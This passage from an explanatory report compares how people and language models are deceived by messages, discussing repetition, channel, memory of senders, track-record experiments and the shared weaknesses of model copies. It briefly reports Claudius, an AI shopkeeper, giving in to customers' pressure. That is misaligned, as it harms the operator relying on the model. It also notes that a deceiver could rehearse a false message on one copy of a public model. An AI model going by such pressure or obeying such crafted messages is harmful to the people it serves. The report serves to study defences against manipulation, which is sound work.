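The gap in research on repetition would be the easiest to fill. Researchers could show people the duplicated tables that made all 13 models tested by Schuster and colleagues switch away from a government agency's answer.

The effect of friendship is harder to compare, because a model has no friends. The closest comparison would be to have a person and a model read the same long correspondence, followed by a request from one of the writers. This would show how each uses the record of a relationship, but the person would feel none of the affection or obligation that the correspondents had.

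To test the effect of the channel, an experimenter could show a person and a model the same request as an email, a chat message or a document. The person would know from experience what usually arrives through each channel, whereas the model would depend on labels that the application supplies.

### Personal ties and the cost of refusing

People and models can respond differently to a message even when they judge it equally well. People sometimes comply to avoid the social consequences of refusing. A model has no friendship or job to lose, so a request that relies mainly on obligation should influence it less.

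Training can lead a model to behave similarly without personal ties to the sender. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, gave in to customers who were not its friends. A model may also consider its user's relationships. An assistant that handles a clerk's email could comply with the director because it reasons that ignoring the director would harm the clerk, which is much the same reason the clerk would have for complying.

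People's relationships can also make them more careful. A clerk who pays a false invoice may have to explain it to colleagues, which gives her a reason to check the next one. A model doesn't have to explain its mistakes to colleagues, so it will check only if its training or instructions lead it to.

### Memory of a sender

People usually remember who misled them, but a model often starts each conversation with no record of the sender, so it may accept claims from someone who misled it the day before. This lack of memory can also protect the model from a patient deceiver, because trust built in one conversation does not carry over to the next.

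Models can use a sender's record when they have one. In another experiment for *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, six models read a log of two villagers' weekly forecasts of the river level, in which one villager had been right 18 times out of 20 and the other 10 times. The models chose to consult the better forecaster at least 96% of the time. They rated a new forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points more likely when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the other villager did. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, taking the records at face value would give probabilities of 90% and 50%, a difference of 40 points. Two models came close to that difference, but most gave the record too little weight.

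Five of the six models also gave more weight to the better forecaster's claims about hidden natural causes, such as what had caused a fever in the village, but his record made little or no difference when he blamed spirits. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, used the record for river forecasts and almost nothing else. No people took part in this experiment, so it cannot show whether they would limit their trust in the same way.

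Giving a model a record is therefore a practical way to make up for its lack of memory, as long as the sender cannot edit the record and the application knows who sent each message.

### One weakness in every copy

People differ in what deceives them, but every copy of a model has the same trained parameters. When Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment, seven of the eight models mostly made the same judgements as before, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.90. Pairs of different models agreed less, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.55, but still more than any model agreed with the posters.

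Suppose a false message has a 10% chance of deceiving any given reader. If 100 people read it and respond independently, about 10 will believe it and about 90 will not. If 100 copies of a model read it and all respond identically, there is a 10% chance that all of them will believe it and a 90% chance that none will. The average number deceived is the same, but with the copies there may be no sceptical reader to warn the rest.

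Copies of a model don't all respond identically, because they have different instructions, read different surrounding text and choose their words partly at random. People also share some weaknesses, as the response to a friend's name in the Indiana study suggests. But a deceiver can test a message on one copy of a public model before sending it to others, and can rarely rehearse in this way for a particular person. A developer's correction to the model can also reach every copy, while an organisation has to train its staff one by one.
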